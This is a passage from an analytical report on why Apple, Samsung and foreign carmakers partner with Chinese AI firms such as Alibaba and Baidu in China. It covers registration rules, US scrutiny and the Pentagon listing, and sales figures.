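Such a model would need its own registration, because the one Apple obtained in July covers on-device services. Apple would also need a lot of Chinese training data. A model trained mostly on English text can translate a Chinese rental contract, but it may have learned little about local tenancy rules or how landlords in Shanghai usually apply them. A Chinese company that has collected text for years has an advantage. Apple developed even its custom model for China with Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Apple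 trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026).

Apple would then need many servers in China. If a quarter of the roughly 95 million owners of suitable iPhones asked four questions a day, the servers would have to handle 95 million questions a day, or about 1,100 per second, and more at busy times. These usage figures are invented, but even much lower ones would require a large operation. A Chinese company would probably have to run part of it.

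The filter would also need constant attention, because a political scandal may break before the next weekly update of the keyword library. Apple would need staff in China who follow the news and official guidance closely enough to decide what the model may say that day. Alibaba already does much of this work for Qwen. Apple's legal responsibility would be much the same either way, but if it did the work alone, it would have to choose the forbidden names and phrases itself and could no longer point to a supplier when a journalist asked about them.

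Apple evidently doesn't expect its own model to be enough for now. *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* relays a Reuters report that Apple planned to combine its Chinese model with Qwen and technology from Baidu. Counterpoint Research expects Apple to favor on-device features in China because it may not control the whole cloud there. Apple's own models could therefore do more of the work as phones become more powerful, without Apple building a Chinese equivalent of its cloud service.

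Samsung would lose more than Apple by relying only on its own models. It would have no search engine for Circle to Search. Samsung also sells far fewer phones in China than Apple, so it would have to spread the cost of a cloud model, a filter and the staff to maintain them over fewer customers.

### Running a Chinese open-weight model themselves

A phone maker could avoid much of the training by downloading an open-weight Qwen model, which would already write good Chinese and refuse many of the questions that Chinese rules forbid. If the phone maker ran the model on servers it controls, Alibaba would receive none of the users' requests and couldn't switch the model off or suddenly change it. The phone maker could test each new version before adopting it.

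Even if the model itself is free, running it costs money. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *Tesla integrates Chinese Doubao AI model for in-vehicle systems* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, a single copy needs 2,800 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB of memory, or about 18 chips with 80 GB each, and a service for millions of people needs many copies. A phone maker could choose a much smaller model, but its answers would probably be worse than those of the models Alibaba itself runs.

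A phone maker that trained Qwen further and offered it from its own servers would also probably need a new registration, because Qwen's covers Alibaba's service. The model's Chinese origin should make the tests easier to pass, but the downloaded version may behave differently from the service the regulator knows, as ChinaTalk's early test of Qwen suggested.

The servers would still have to be in China, probably with a Chinese operator. Alibaba's cloud division is an obvious candidate, so a company that avoided Alibaba's model might still rent Alibaba's servers. The company would also still need a filter for the answers and a supplier of search results. Some open-weight licenses set extra conditions for companies with very many users.

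Small open-weight models that run on the phone are the easiest for Apple and Samsung to adopt because they need no servers. But both companies already have small models of their own, so they have the least need for these. A downloaded model would mainly help with hard questions, where most of the other obstacles remain.

### What a partner supplies besides the model

The table compares the three ways to offer a large cloud model in China without depending on an American supplier. Several entries are inferences from the Chinese rules, because neither Apple nor Samsung has tried all three.

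| | Phone maker's own model | Open-weight Chinese model run by the phone maker | Chinese partner's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | New | Probably new | The partner already has one |
| Data centers in China | Probably needs a Chinese operator | Probably needs a Chinese operator | The partner's |
| Filter and its updates | Phone maker's task | Phone maker's task | Mostly the partner's task |
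| Chinese web search | Needs another supplier | Needs another supplier | Available from Baidu, for example |
| Who can read the requests | Phone maker, perhaps also the operator | Phone maker, perhaps also the operator | The partner |
| Who decides when the model changes | Phone maker | Phone maker | The partner |

Using the partner's service requires the least new work but gives the phone maker the least control. Speed probably matters a lot, because a phone maker that builds its own service has to hire people, find servers and complete registration before it can launch, while its competitors are already selling phones with AI.

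A phone maker needs more than a model. Counterpoint Research expects Apple to depend on Chinese companies for search and probably also for data storage and cloud infrastructure. Search matters because a language model learns from text collected before a certain date. To answer reliably whether a museum in Chengdu is open this Monday, for example, the model needs a current web page, which Baidu's search index can supply.

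Chinese partners could also connect an assistant to shops, maps and payments. Alibaba owns the shopping site Taobao and the map service Amap, and its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. Baidu has its own map service. If an iPhone owner asks for a clay teapot under 300 yuan, delivered by Friday, any good model can describe what to look for, but to buy one the assistant has to check a shop's stock, use the right address and make a payment. Alibaba can arrange most of this among companies it owns or is closely tied to, while Apple or OpenAI would have to negotiate with each service.

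These connections don't explain the first release, because Alibaba has announced that Qwen will answer questions and create text on the iPhone, not that it will order or pay for anything. The connections may matter more if Apple later offers an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in apps for the user. Even then, Apple might prefer to connect to several shops rather than let one partner steer customers toward its own shops.

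### What foreign carmakers use

Several foreign carmakers have also turned to Chinese models for their voice assistants. Tesla announced on 31 July 2026 that it was adding ByteDance's Doubao to its Model 3, Y, S and X cars in China, according to China Daily's *Tesla China announces software partnership with Doubao* (2026). Xinhua reports that drivers can use it to chat, listen to stories or practice English. Mercedes-Benz expanded its partnership with ByteDance in September 2025 to bring Doubao to its electric cars.

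BMW chose different suppliers. According to *ai语音助手* (格子衫程序员, 2026), a blog post on Sina's car site, the new BMW i3 uses models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, adapted to the way Chinese customers speak. The post gives no source, so it is weak evidence for the details.

Tesla is the most informative case because its cars use Grok, a model developed by another of Elon Musk's companies, in the United States but Doubao in China. The columnist 听风译码 (2026) points out this contrast in *自研大模型的马斯克，把豆包装进了特斯拉*. A supplier's refusal would stop Apple from using ChatGPT in China, but it is a less likely explanation for Tesla's choice because Musk runs both companies. The remaining explanations are the Chinese rules, the work of meeting them, or Doubao's advantage in spoken Chinese. Grok's developer could still have its own reasons to avoid China, including its relations with the American government.

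According to 格子衫程序员, Tesla's Chinese assistant, Doubao, can't yet control the car's functions, whereas its American one, Grok, can. Qwen is similarly limited on the iPhone, where it answers questions but doesn't carry out tasks across apps. Tesla and Apple may want to keep a supplier's model from controlling their products, or they may have started with the features that are easiest to add.

Foreign carmakers also use Chinese models in China, so the practice isn't peculiar to phones. Tesla's cars don't need Google's mobile services, so the absence of those services from China can't explain why Tesla uses Doubao there. But China's generative AI rules cover public services in cars as well as on phones, so we can't tell from the carmakers' choices what foreign companies would choose without those rules.

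Chinese carmakers are also a useful comparison, because they do not need a local partner to enter their own market. 听风译码 says that Doubao is in 7 million cars and reaches all mainstream carmakers. The second claim sounds like advertising and depends on which companies count as mainstream. But if the first figure is even roughly right, many Chinese carmakers must also buy a ready-made model. That can be a sensible decision for a company whose main business is making cars or phones, whether the company is Chinese or foreign.

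### What South Korean developers choose

South Korean developers' choices show how far Chinese models can spread where Chinese law doesn't apply and American models are readily available. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, studied these choices for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea by counting the models that Korea-linked accounts had adapted from existing ones and published on Hugging Face between January and August. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports the results, which Rockbridge released in October.

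In this count, Qwen had a 46.8% share, more than all American models combined. Google's Gemma followed with 14.7%, and Meta's Llama had 13.8%. Chinese models together had 49.3%. Korean models had 14.9%, including 9.3% for LG's Exaone, the most popular of them. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025, so it more than doubled within a year.

No Chinese regulator forced these developers to use Qwen, and cost seems to be one of their reasons. An official quoted by Moon said that their high-traffic services run mainly on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. This makes sense for a service that pays for computing with every answer, since small savings per request add up.

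Korean policy, if anything, favors domestic models. The government has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into a program to develop alternatives to foreign models. Earlier in 2026 the program eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet group Naver, because its use of Qwen components violated the requirement for technological independence. The same concern applies to running a downloaded Chinese model, since a company can operate the model entirely by itself and still depend on the Chinese developer for its most important parts.

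But the study leaves out most of Qwen's strongest American competitors. Developers can adapt a model and publish it on Hugging Face only if they can download its parameters, and they can't download those of the main GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A Korean company that pays OpenAI for every answer wouldn't appear in these figures. Qwen's lead is therefore mainly over Gemma, Llama and other open-weight models. It shows that Qwen can win customers on price and quality, but not that phone makers would prefer it to every other model on the market.

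Where American models are available, Apple and Samsung have chosen to use them. Apple uses Gemini technology and offers ChatGPT, and Samsung uses Google's models even in South Korea, where many developers build on Qwen. Both companies have existing ties to Google that may influence these choices, and their needs differ from those of a small developer. Still, if Qwen's price and quality were enough to explain why the companies use Chinese models in China, Samsung would have had good reason to use Qwen in South Korea too.

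## Apple's route from first talks to launch, and the governments' part in it

Alibaba confirmed its partnership with Apple in February 2025, but Apple did not start testing the result in China until almost 21 months later. The Chinese government largely controlled the timing, because Apple could not launch without registration and permits. The American government questioned the deal and later put both of Apple's Chinese partners on a list of alleged military companies, but Apple could still use their AI in China.

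| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Apple considers Baidu as its main Chinese AI partner |
| 13 February 2025 | Alibaba's chairman confirms that Apple has chosen Alibaba |
| May 2025 | The New York Times reports that the White House and Congress are questioning the deal |
| June 2025 | The Financial Times reports that the applications in China have stalled |
| November 2025 | Apple puts a feedback form for Chinese users online |
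| March 2026 | Apple Intelligence briefly appears on iPhones in China without approval |
| 8 June 2026 | The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies |
| 15 July 2026 | The CAC announces the registration of Apple Intelligence and six other services |
| 29 September 2026 | Apple receives new network access permits, which users discover in October |
| 30 October 2026 | Apple announces the test version |
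| 4 November 2026 | Testing begins in China |

### Why Apple chose Alibaba

Baidu was Apple's first choice as primary partner in 2024, but its models did not meet Apple's requirements, according to MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China*. Firstpost's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring its AI services* (2025) relays earlier press reports that Baidu's models had trouble giving satisfactory answers, and that Apple refused to give Baidu more access to user data to improve them.

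These disputes were closely connected, because developers learn a lot from real questions that their models answer badly. If Ernie kept misunderstanding iPhone owners who asked Siri about train tickets, Baidu could use those conversations to train a better version. Because Apple refused, Baidu would have had to improve Ernie's answers without them.

Samsung had put Ernie into the Galaxy S24 in January of the same year, so the model was evidently good enough for some phone features. Samsung may have had lower standards, but it also seems to have needed less from Ernie, which mainly interpreted pictures for a search engine and helped with notes. Apple wanted a model that could answer almost anything a user might ask Siri.

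Apple also considered Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance, but Firstpost reports that neither met its standards. Apple also passed over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just attracted worldwide attention with a model that cost much less to develop than its rivals. Firstpost places the talks with Tencent and ByteDance after the break with Baidu, and says Apple was still working with Baidu in December 2024. That leaves very little time for those talks, because Apple and Alibaba had submitted jointly developed features to the regulator by 12 February. Apple more likely talked to several companies at once.

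Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, announced the choice at a conference in Dubai. He said Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us." 9to5Mac noted in May 2025 that Apple had yet to acknowledge the partnership. Apple confirmed Qwen's role when it announced the test version, more than 20 months after Tsai's remarks. Apple rarely discusses unfinished products, so its silence may not have been political.

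It is less clear why Alibaba won. Qwen's quality, which 9to5Mac described as improving rapidly, is a better explanation than the one Firstpost gives. Firstpost credits data from Alibaba's shopping sites, which would let its models adapt to each customer's habits, but nothing Apple or Alibaba announced in 2026 works that way. Alibaba's terms may also have helped. It later promised not to train on iPhone users' requests, a condition Baidu reportedly would not accept.

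Baidu kept part of its role. On the day of the registration in July 2026, a Baidu representative told the South China Morning Post that the company was working with Apple on AI features for China, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). Baidu still handles picture search, which depends more on Baidu's index of web pages than on how well Ernie answers questions.

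### From the application to the test version

Apple and Alibaba submitted several jointly developed products to the CAC in early 2025. By June, the applications had stalled, according to a Financial Times report summarized in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). Two people familiar with the matter blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty. One said that Beijing now took longer to review American deals, particularly in sensitive fields such as AI, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, had to give final clearance. The State Council was also involved in the trade negotiations with Washington. The companies and the Chinese authorities did not respond to the newspaper.

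Apple's application may have started moving again soon afterwards. Its registration number contains the date 16 June 2025, twelve days after iClarified's article. If that is when the application reached the national regulator, the local office may have forwarded it just after the newspaper described it as stuck. Apple may also have submitted a new, separate application for its on-device service.

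In November 2025, Apple put a form on its website for feedback on Apple Intelligence, including its writing tools, photo editing and notification summaries. The form asked for a phone number beginning with +86, China's country code. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025) took this as a sign that the launch was getting closer. Apple was evidently preparing for Chinese users by then, but even a test version didn't reach them for another year.

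Apple Intelligence appeared early on some iPhones in mainland China in March 2026, then disappeared. City News Service reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought this was a mistake, because Apple would hardly introduce AI in one of its most important markets without an announcement, or in the middle of the night local time. The software also seemed to use Google for reverse image searches, although China blocks Google's services.

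The Google search suggests that these iPhones were running the international version of Apple Intelligence, since the Chinese version uses Baidu instead. Apple's software has to check which phones should not have the features, and this check probably failed. Support staff told local media that Apple had not officially released the features in China. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval*, one of them said it was a "normal technical situation" for the features to appear after a system update.

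The mistake was potentially serious, because Apple briefly offered the Chinese public a generative AI service that the CAC had not registered. TNW writes that this exposed the company to regulatory risk. But the CAC registered Apple Intelligence about four months later, so any damage to the application was limited. The regulator may have accepted the mistake as an accident, or it may have made Apple wait a little longer.

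Registration did not lead to an immediate launch either. In August, Apple's support page still listed the features as not currently working for residents of China. The new network access permits came 76 days after the CAC's announcement. Another 36 days later, TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reported that developers with compatible iPhones were testing the features. Apple may have used some of this time to finish the software, so Chinese officials may not have caused the whole delay.

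### Whether politics caused the delay

Some evidence besides its two unnamed sources supports the Financial Times's explanation. The trade dispute was tense in the spring of 2025. In May, President Trump threatened Apple and Samsung with a tariff of at least 25% on devices they sold to Americans but made outside the United States. The CAC also registered more than 250 other AI services in the second half of 2025, while Apple waited, so it was not too busy or too cautious to approve anything.

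TNW reports that Beijing also ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI developer. Beijing had less reason to object to the Apple deal, because Apple is buying a service from Alibaba rather than taking over a Chinese company, and the deal brings Alibaba new users.

The July 2026 list is evidence that the delay was ordinary. The CAC registered all seven phone makers on it at once, including Huawei and Xiaomi, and Caixin reports that these were the first smartphone AI services it had cleared. If Beijing had held Apple back because it was American, Apple's Chinese competitors would probably have completed registration first. Samsung, a South Korean company with no direct part in the dispute between Washington and Beijing, was registered no earlier than Apple. The CAC may simply have needed time to decide how to examine AI that runs on a phone. The security standard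 that sets special duties for such models took effect only in November 2025.

But we can't tell from the shared date whether all seven companies waited equally long, because nobody outside the process knows when the other six applied. If they applied in the spring of 2026, they waited a few months, while Apple waited more than a year. The delay also hurt them less. Samsung had been selling Galaxy AI in China since 2024, and Chinese phone makers had offered AI features well before Apple, so they could keep selling phones with AI while the CAC examined their on-device services, whereas Apple had no AI features on the market there. The CAC could even have held up the whole group until the State Council agreed to Apple's registration.

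The registration numbers could help show whether politics delayed Apple. Someone with phones from several of the companies could look up the numbers and compare the dates they contain. If the other companies' numbers also date from mid-2025, the CAC probably reviewed everyone slowly. If they date from 2026, Apple probably waited longer than its competitors, which would make politics a more likely reason.

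The timing of the approval is also hard to connect with the state of relations between the two countries. The CAC announced it five weeks after the Pentagon had listed Alibaba and Baidu, and about three weeks after Beijing had imposed sanctions on ten American military-related companies. If Beijing wanted to use Apple to put pressure on Washington, it had good reason to keep the company waiting then. But Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had met in Beijing that spring, and both governments were trying to stabilize relations, so the approval could have been a friendly gesture. A political explanation is difficult to test here because it fits both good and bad relations.

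Politics probably slowed the review in the first half of 2025, since two people with knowledge of the matter said so at the time. There is no comparable testimony about the following year, and the new procedure for on-device AI explains the later delay at least as well. Apple may also have caused some of the delay. Its own models needed a filter and probably further training to meet the Chinese rules, and its application could hardly move quickly until that work was done.

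### What Washington asked in 2025

The New York Times reported on 17 May 2025 that the White House and members of Congress were scrutinizing Apple's deal with Alibaba. According to a Reuters summary of the report, carried in DealStreetAsia's *Trump administration concerned by Apple's plan to put Alibaba's AI on iPhones*, officials feared that the deal would help Alibaba improve its AI, spread censored Chinese chatbots, and expose Apple further to Chinese laws on censorship and data sharing.

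According to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025), US officials feared that Chinese companies could use data from the partnership to improve their models, and that the Chinese military might benefit. Defense and intelligence officials were examining Alibaba's ties to the Communist Party and the army. The administration reportedly also discussed a list that would ban American companies from doing business with Alibaba.

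Officials from the White House and the House Select Committee on China questioned Apple's executives about what data Alibaba would receive and what Apple had promised Chinese regulators. The executives could not answer most of the questions, according to anonymous sources cited by The American Bazaar. Apple may not have settled the terms by then, since its applications were still under review. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, sharply criticized the lack of transparency. Alibaba's shares fell as investors reacted to the reports, according to Yang (2025) in *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*.

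Apple and Alibaba's 2026 announcements answer some of these concerns. If Alibaba keeps its promise about training, iPhone users' questions will not directly improve Qwen. The deal also adds little to the spread of censored chatbots as long as it mainly reaches people in mainland China, where competing AI services must follow the same content rules. The concern about Apple's exposure to Chinese law was better founded. Apple has had to register its own models with the CAC and very probably restricts their output with a Chinese company's filter.

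The US government could do little about the deal beyond asking questions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told both companies it was concerned, but iClarified reports that it had no legal mechanism to block the partnership. Export controls mainly restrict what American companies supply to others, but most of the technology in this deal was to go from Alibaba to Apple's customers in China.

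Congress remained suspicious of Alibaba for reasons unrelated to Apple. In September 2025, Republican and Democratic leaders of two House committees, including Krishnamoorthi, wrote a letter objecting on security grounds to Alibaba's role in the 2028 Olympic Games in Los Angeles. The House Select Committee on China's *Protecting U.S. Infrastructure* (2025) calls the company a key part of the Communist Party's system of digital surveillance and censorship.

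### Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, the Department of Defense added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Lawyers call it the 1260H list, after the section of the 2021 defense act that requires it. The department had posted a similar version in February and withdrawn it within an hour. Tencent had been on the list since 2025, so the list now includes three of the companies Apple reportedly considered as partners.

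Under the law, a company can be designated a Chinese military company if it is affiliated with certain government bodies and does business in the United States, even if it doesn't make weapons or work for the army. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds for designating both Alibaba and Baidu: their indirect affiliation with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and their affiliation with the industry ministry (MIIT). In the department's view, the MIIT affiliation makes each company a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology and industry for military purposes.

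The notice is weak public evidence of military work because it doesn't describe anything that Alibaba or Baidu has supplied to the Chinese military. But the law requires the department to publish only the unclassified part of the list, so the department may have undisclosed evidence.

Both companies reject the designation. Alibaba told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that it "is not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu said there was no credible justification for its inclusion (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026).

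Alibaba also sued the department in a federal court in California later that month. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, Tang's (2026) report for the Associated Press, summarizes the petition. Alibaba argues that it has an independent board, holds no military license and has no relationship with the commission for state-owned companies. It says the industry ministry is its regulator, not its affiliate, and that every company in China, including American ones, has to deal with the ministry.

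Apple's experience partly supports this argument. The ministry that the Pentagon links to Alibaba also issues network access permits for iPhones. If following the ministry's rules were enough to create an affiliation, Apple would be affiliated with it too. The Pentagon may mean a closer relationship, but its notice doesn't specify what the affiliation consists of.

Alibaba may still find it hard to get off the list. American courts generally defer to the government in such cases, and the department had successfully defended its use of the list up to June, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025 and has appealed.

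So far, Alibaba has won on a narrower question, its access to lobbyists. A related law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. After the June listing, Alibaba lost dozens of lobbyists in Washington. A judge temporarily restored its access to them in July, according to Stanciuc's *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban* (2026). On 26 October, a federal judge in San Jose ordered the administration to stop enforcing the lobbying ban in Alibaba's case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The ruling makes it easier for Alibaba to argue its case in Washington, but it did not remove the company from the list or affect Baidu's listing.

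### What the listing means for Apple and Samsung

The listing doesn't forbid Apple to use or pay for Qwen or Baidu's search in China. According to the law firm Cleary (2026), it does not prohibit all dealings with listed companies. Its main direct effect is on what the Pentagon may buy. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with Alibaba or Baidu. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy other suppliers' products or services that include those of a listed company. This law does not bind other federal agencies.

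Apple could go on selling ordinary American iPhones to the Pentagon after that date, because they don't come with Qwen. The rule could matter only in unusual cases, such as an American military attaché in Beijing wanting to buy an iPhone in a local shop in 2028. The Pentagon's lawyers would then have to decide whether a Qwen connection that the owner may never switch on counts as part of the phone. WilmerHale notes an exception for products that merely contain a listed company's components, but it isn't obvious that this covers a service running on Alibaba's servers.

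The lobbying rule could affect Apple more directly if Apple wanted a Pentagon contract, because it would have to avoid lobbying firms that also work for a listed company. The October ruling removes this problem for firms that work for Alibaba, though probably not for those that work for Baidu.

Supplying technology to a listed company requires more care than buying from one. The listing doesn't itself ban exports to Alibaba, but Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) treats it as a warning sign for exporters. Apple might have to consider this if it gave Alibaba technical details of Apple's models, for instance to help Alibaba fit a filter to them.

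Stronger measures could follow. The defense act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the president to report to Congress on whether companies on the Pentagon's list also belong on a Treasury list, which would prohibit Americans from trading their shares. That would hurt Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in the United States, but it wouldn't stop Apple from buying their services. Stopping Apple would require a different measure, such as the ban that officials reportedly discussed in 2025. In July 2026, according to TNW, American lawmakers were considering how to limit the adoption of Chinese AI models by American companies. A law that banned American companies from using the models anywhere could force Apple to remove Qwen from its iPhones in China, but those phones would not be affected if the ban covered only use within the United States.

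Samsung is not an American company, but its work with Baidu could also have consequences in Washington. The Treasury Department has proposed a program that would speed up national security reviews for frequent foreign investors. Cleary says it would exclude investors that provide others with products or services using components, equipment or infrastructure from a listed company. Galaxy phones in China use Baidu's servers for Circle to Search, so Samsung might not qualify. In that case, it could still invest in the United States but would go through the ordinary, slower review.

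## What the partnerships do for sales and what they cost in independence

Jie's November report in the Korea Herald is based on the claim that foreign phone makers need Chinese AI to compete in China. Sales figures for 2026 provide little support for this so far. Apple's revenue in Greater China grew 28% in the fiscal year that ended in September, before Apple Intelligence was available on the mainland. Samsung has offered AI features with Baidu's help since January 2024 but still sells very few phones there.

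### Who sells phones in China

Phone makers shipped about 57.9 million smartphones in China in the third quarter of 2026, 15.4% fewer than a year earlier, according to preliminary estimates in IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). IDC, a market research company, counts the phones that makers deliver to shops and distributors, which can differ from the number customers buy in the same months. The last column of the table shows IDC's market shares multiplied by its estimate of total shipments.

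| Company | Share, Q3 2026 | Share, Q3 2025 | Change in shipments | Phones shipped, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 21.1% | 15.2% | +17.3% | 12.2 million |
| Apple | 17.8% | 15.8% | −4.3% | 10.3 million |
| OPPO | 15.5% | 15.9% | −17.6% | 9.0 million |
| vivo | 15.3% | 17.2% | −24.9% | 8.9 million |
| Xiaomi | 13.8% | 14.7% | −20.4% | 8.0 million |
| Honor | 13.0% | 14.4% | −24.2% | 7.5 million |
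| Others, including Samsung | 3.5% | 6.8% | −56.0% | 2.0 million |

Other research companies' estimates differ somewhat. Counterpoint Research estimated that shipments fell 10%, with Huawei at 21.3% of the market and Apple at 19.5%, according to 金融界's *中国智能手机三季度出货量降10%，创2012年以来同期新低，华为、苹果居份额前二* (2026). That notice is AI-generated, but 快科技 reports the same decline and a matching combined share of 40.8% for the two companies. Omdia counted 59.3 million phones, down 12%, according to Telecompaper's *China smartphone shipments plunge to lowest Q3 level since 2013*. IDC also found a steep decline and, like Counterpoint, ranked Huawei first and Apple second.

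Samsung is too small in China for IDC to list separately, but IDC's figures give a range for its sales. It shipped at most the 2.0 million phones in the "others" row. It shipped at least about 142,000 phones, based on 金融界's *IDC：存储涨价抑制需求，今年Q3中国智能手机出货约5806万台同比下滑15.2%* (2026), which reports IDC's later count and puts Samsung at 8.0% of the 1.77 million folding phones shipped. Samsung's share of the whole market was therefore between about 0.2% and 3.5%, probably nearer the bottom because the "others" row also covers many small brands. Farooqui (2026), in *Rumored Samsung plan to revive phone sales in China likely won't work*, calls its share "practically non-existent".

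### How Apple grew without AI features on the mainland

Apple reports its revenue for Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, every quarter.

| Quarter ending in | Greater China revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $25.53 billion | +38% |
| March 2026 | $20.50 billion | +28% |
| June 2026 | $18.82 billion | about +22% |
| September 2026 | $17.54 billion | +21% |
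| Whole fiscal year | $82.39 billion | +28% |

The December figure is in Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The later figures are Apple's results as relayed in the data site opencapital.sh's *Greater China — Net Sales*, the investment adviser Rivkin's *Apple (APPL:NASDAQ)* and Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). Apple's worldwide revenue grew 15% in the same fiscal year, so Greater China's revenue grew nearly twice as fast as the company's.

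Some of this growth was a recovery from fiscal 2025, when Apple's Greater China revenue fell 3.8% to $64.38 billion, according to opencapital.sh's *Apple AAPL Business Segments*. But revenue was still about 23% higher than in fiscal 2024.

The figures also include Macs, iPads and services, as well as sales in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Apple Intelligence was already available. Apple's phone shipments within China, which exclude these, also grew in the first half of the year. IDC (2026) reported that Apple and Huawei each shipped roughly 20% more phones in the second quarter, while the market shrank 4.3%. On Apple's November call with analysts, its new chief executive, John Ternus, credited the growth in Greater China mainly to the iPhone and then to the Mac, according to 凤凰网.

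In the third quarter, Apple's shipments in China fell 4.3% while its Greater China revenue rose 21%. IDC attributes the fall to a smaller range of new iPhones this year. Apple seems to have earned more per phone, though Mac sales also contributed to the rise in revenue.

Apple's revenue in Greater China still fell short of analysts' expectations in the last two quarters. Analysts expected $19.6 billion for the June quarter and $18.75 billion for the September quarter, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). The missing AI features probably don't explain the shortfalls, because analysts knew about them when they made their forecasts. A likelier reason for the September shortfall is that the quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, as 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026) points out.

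### What sold the iPhones instead

The iPhone 17, released in September 2025, explains the start of the growth well. Will Wong, an analyst at IDC, told Reuters that the basic model attracted customers looking for good value (Pan and Goh, October 2025). Apple regained first place in China the following quarter because of the iPhone 17 series, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026). The Chinese market shrank by only 0.3% that quarter, so Apple's 38% growth had little to do with a general slump among its competitors.

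From the spring of 2026, a shortage of memory chips also helped Apple. Phones and some AI servers use the same type of low-power working memory. *How Samsung, Apple are overcoming China's smartphone chip crunch* (Jie, April 2026) reported industry sources' view that demand from Nvidia, which makes AI chips, was leaving less of this memory for phones. Apple can pay a premium and secures supplies with long-term contracts and advance payments. Samsung makes its own memory chips. Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo have neither advantage, and they sell many cheap phones, whose buyers are sensitive to price increases.

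The memory shortage hurts cheap phones most because their makers earn less on each one. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that memory costs a phone maker $25 more per phone. Xiaomi's gross margin on phones, the share of the price left after the direct costs of making them, was 10.9% in 2025. That is about $22 on a $200 phone, so Xiaomi would lose money on each one unless it raised the price. Apple's gross margin on hardware was 40.1% in the June quarter, according to its *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026). That is $401 on a $1,000 phone, and the extra memory cost would reduce it to $376. Apple's margin covers all its hardware worldwide and includes tariff refunds, but the difference between the two companies is large enough to remain after correcting for both.

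Apple could therefore keep its prices down when other companies could not. Arthur Guo, an analyst at IDC, said that Apple and Huawei held their prices steady in the second quarter while competitors raised theirs, which gave hesitant customers a reason to buy. By the third quarter, phones under $200 had lost 13.9 percentage points of market share, and phones over $600 had gained 7.1.

AI may therefore have helped iPhone sales in China more through its effect on the memory market than through any feature on the phone. The memory shortage also affects Apple, which reported supply constraints and rising component costs in its June filing and warned that price increases could reduce demand for its products.

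The Chinese brands' results are also evidence against AI as a main cause. OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Honor all offered generative AI features, and each shipped about 18% to 25% fewer phones in the third quarter. Huawei also had AI features and grew strongly, but IDC attributes that growth to its varied designs and modest price increases.

Despite this evidence, Apple might have sold even more iPhones if Chinese buyers had had the same AI features as buyers elsewhere. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* argues that the delay put Apple at a disadvantage against Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO. It also reports that iPhone shipments in China rose more than 24% in the second quarter, so any disadvantage was small compared with Apple's other advantages at the time.

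### Why AI has not revived Samsung

Samsung led the Chinese smartphone market in 2013 but had only about 1% of it by 2018, six years before Baidu's models appeared on its phones. Galaxy AI's features would have had to win back customers who had left years earlier for Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo or Apple, all of which now have their own AI features or are about to.

The success Samsung does have in China seems to come from its hardware. It ranks second there in folding phones, well behind Huawei, which has more than 70% of that market. IDC attributes Samsung's position to the Galaxy Z Fold8, which opens to a wider screen than earlier folding phones.

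Samsung's experience shows that a Chinese AI partner isn't enough to succeed in China. Samsung might have sold even fewer phones without Circle to Search or a modern Bixby, so the partnership may still have helped. But its experience makes it unlikely that AI features alone could explain a large difference in sales between two brands.

### Whether buyers choose phones for AI

Counterpoint Research describes Chinese consumers as "arguably" among the world's most aware of AI and most interested in it, and says iPhone owners in China have been waiting anxiously for the features. It gives no survey results for either claim. Consumers who are interested in AI may also not be willing to pay for it. A buyer may like having live translation but still choose a phone for its camera, battery or price.

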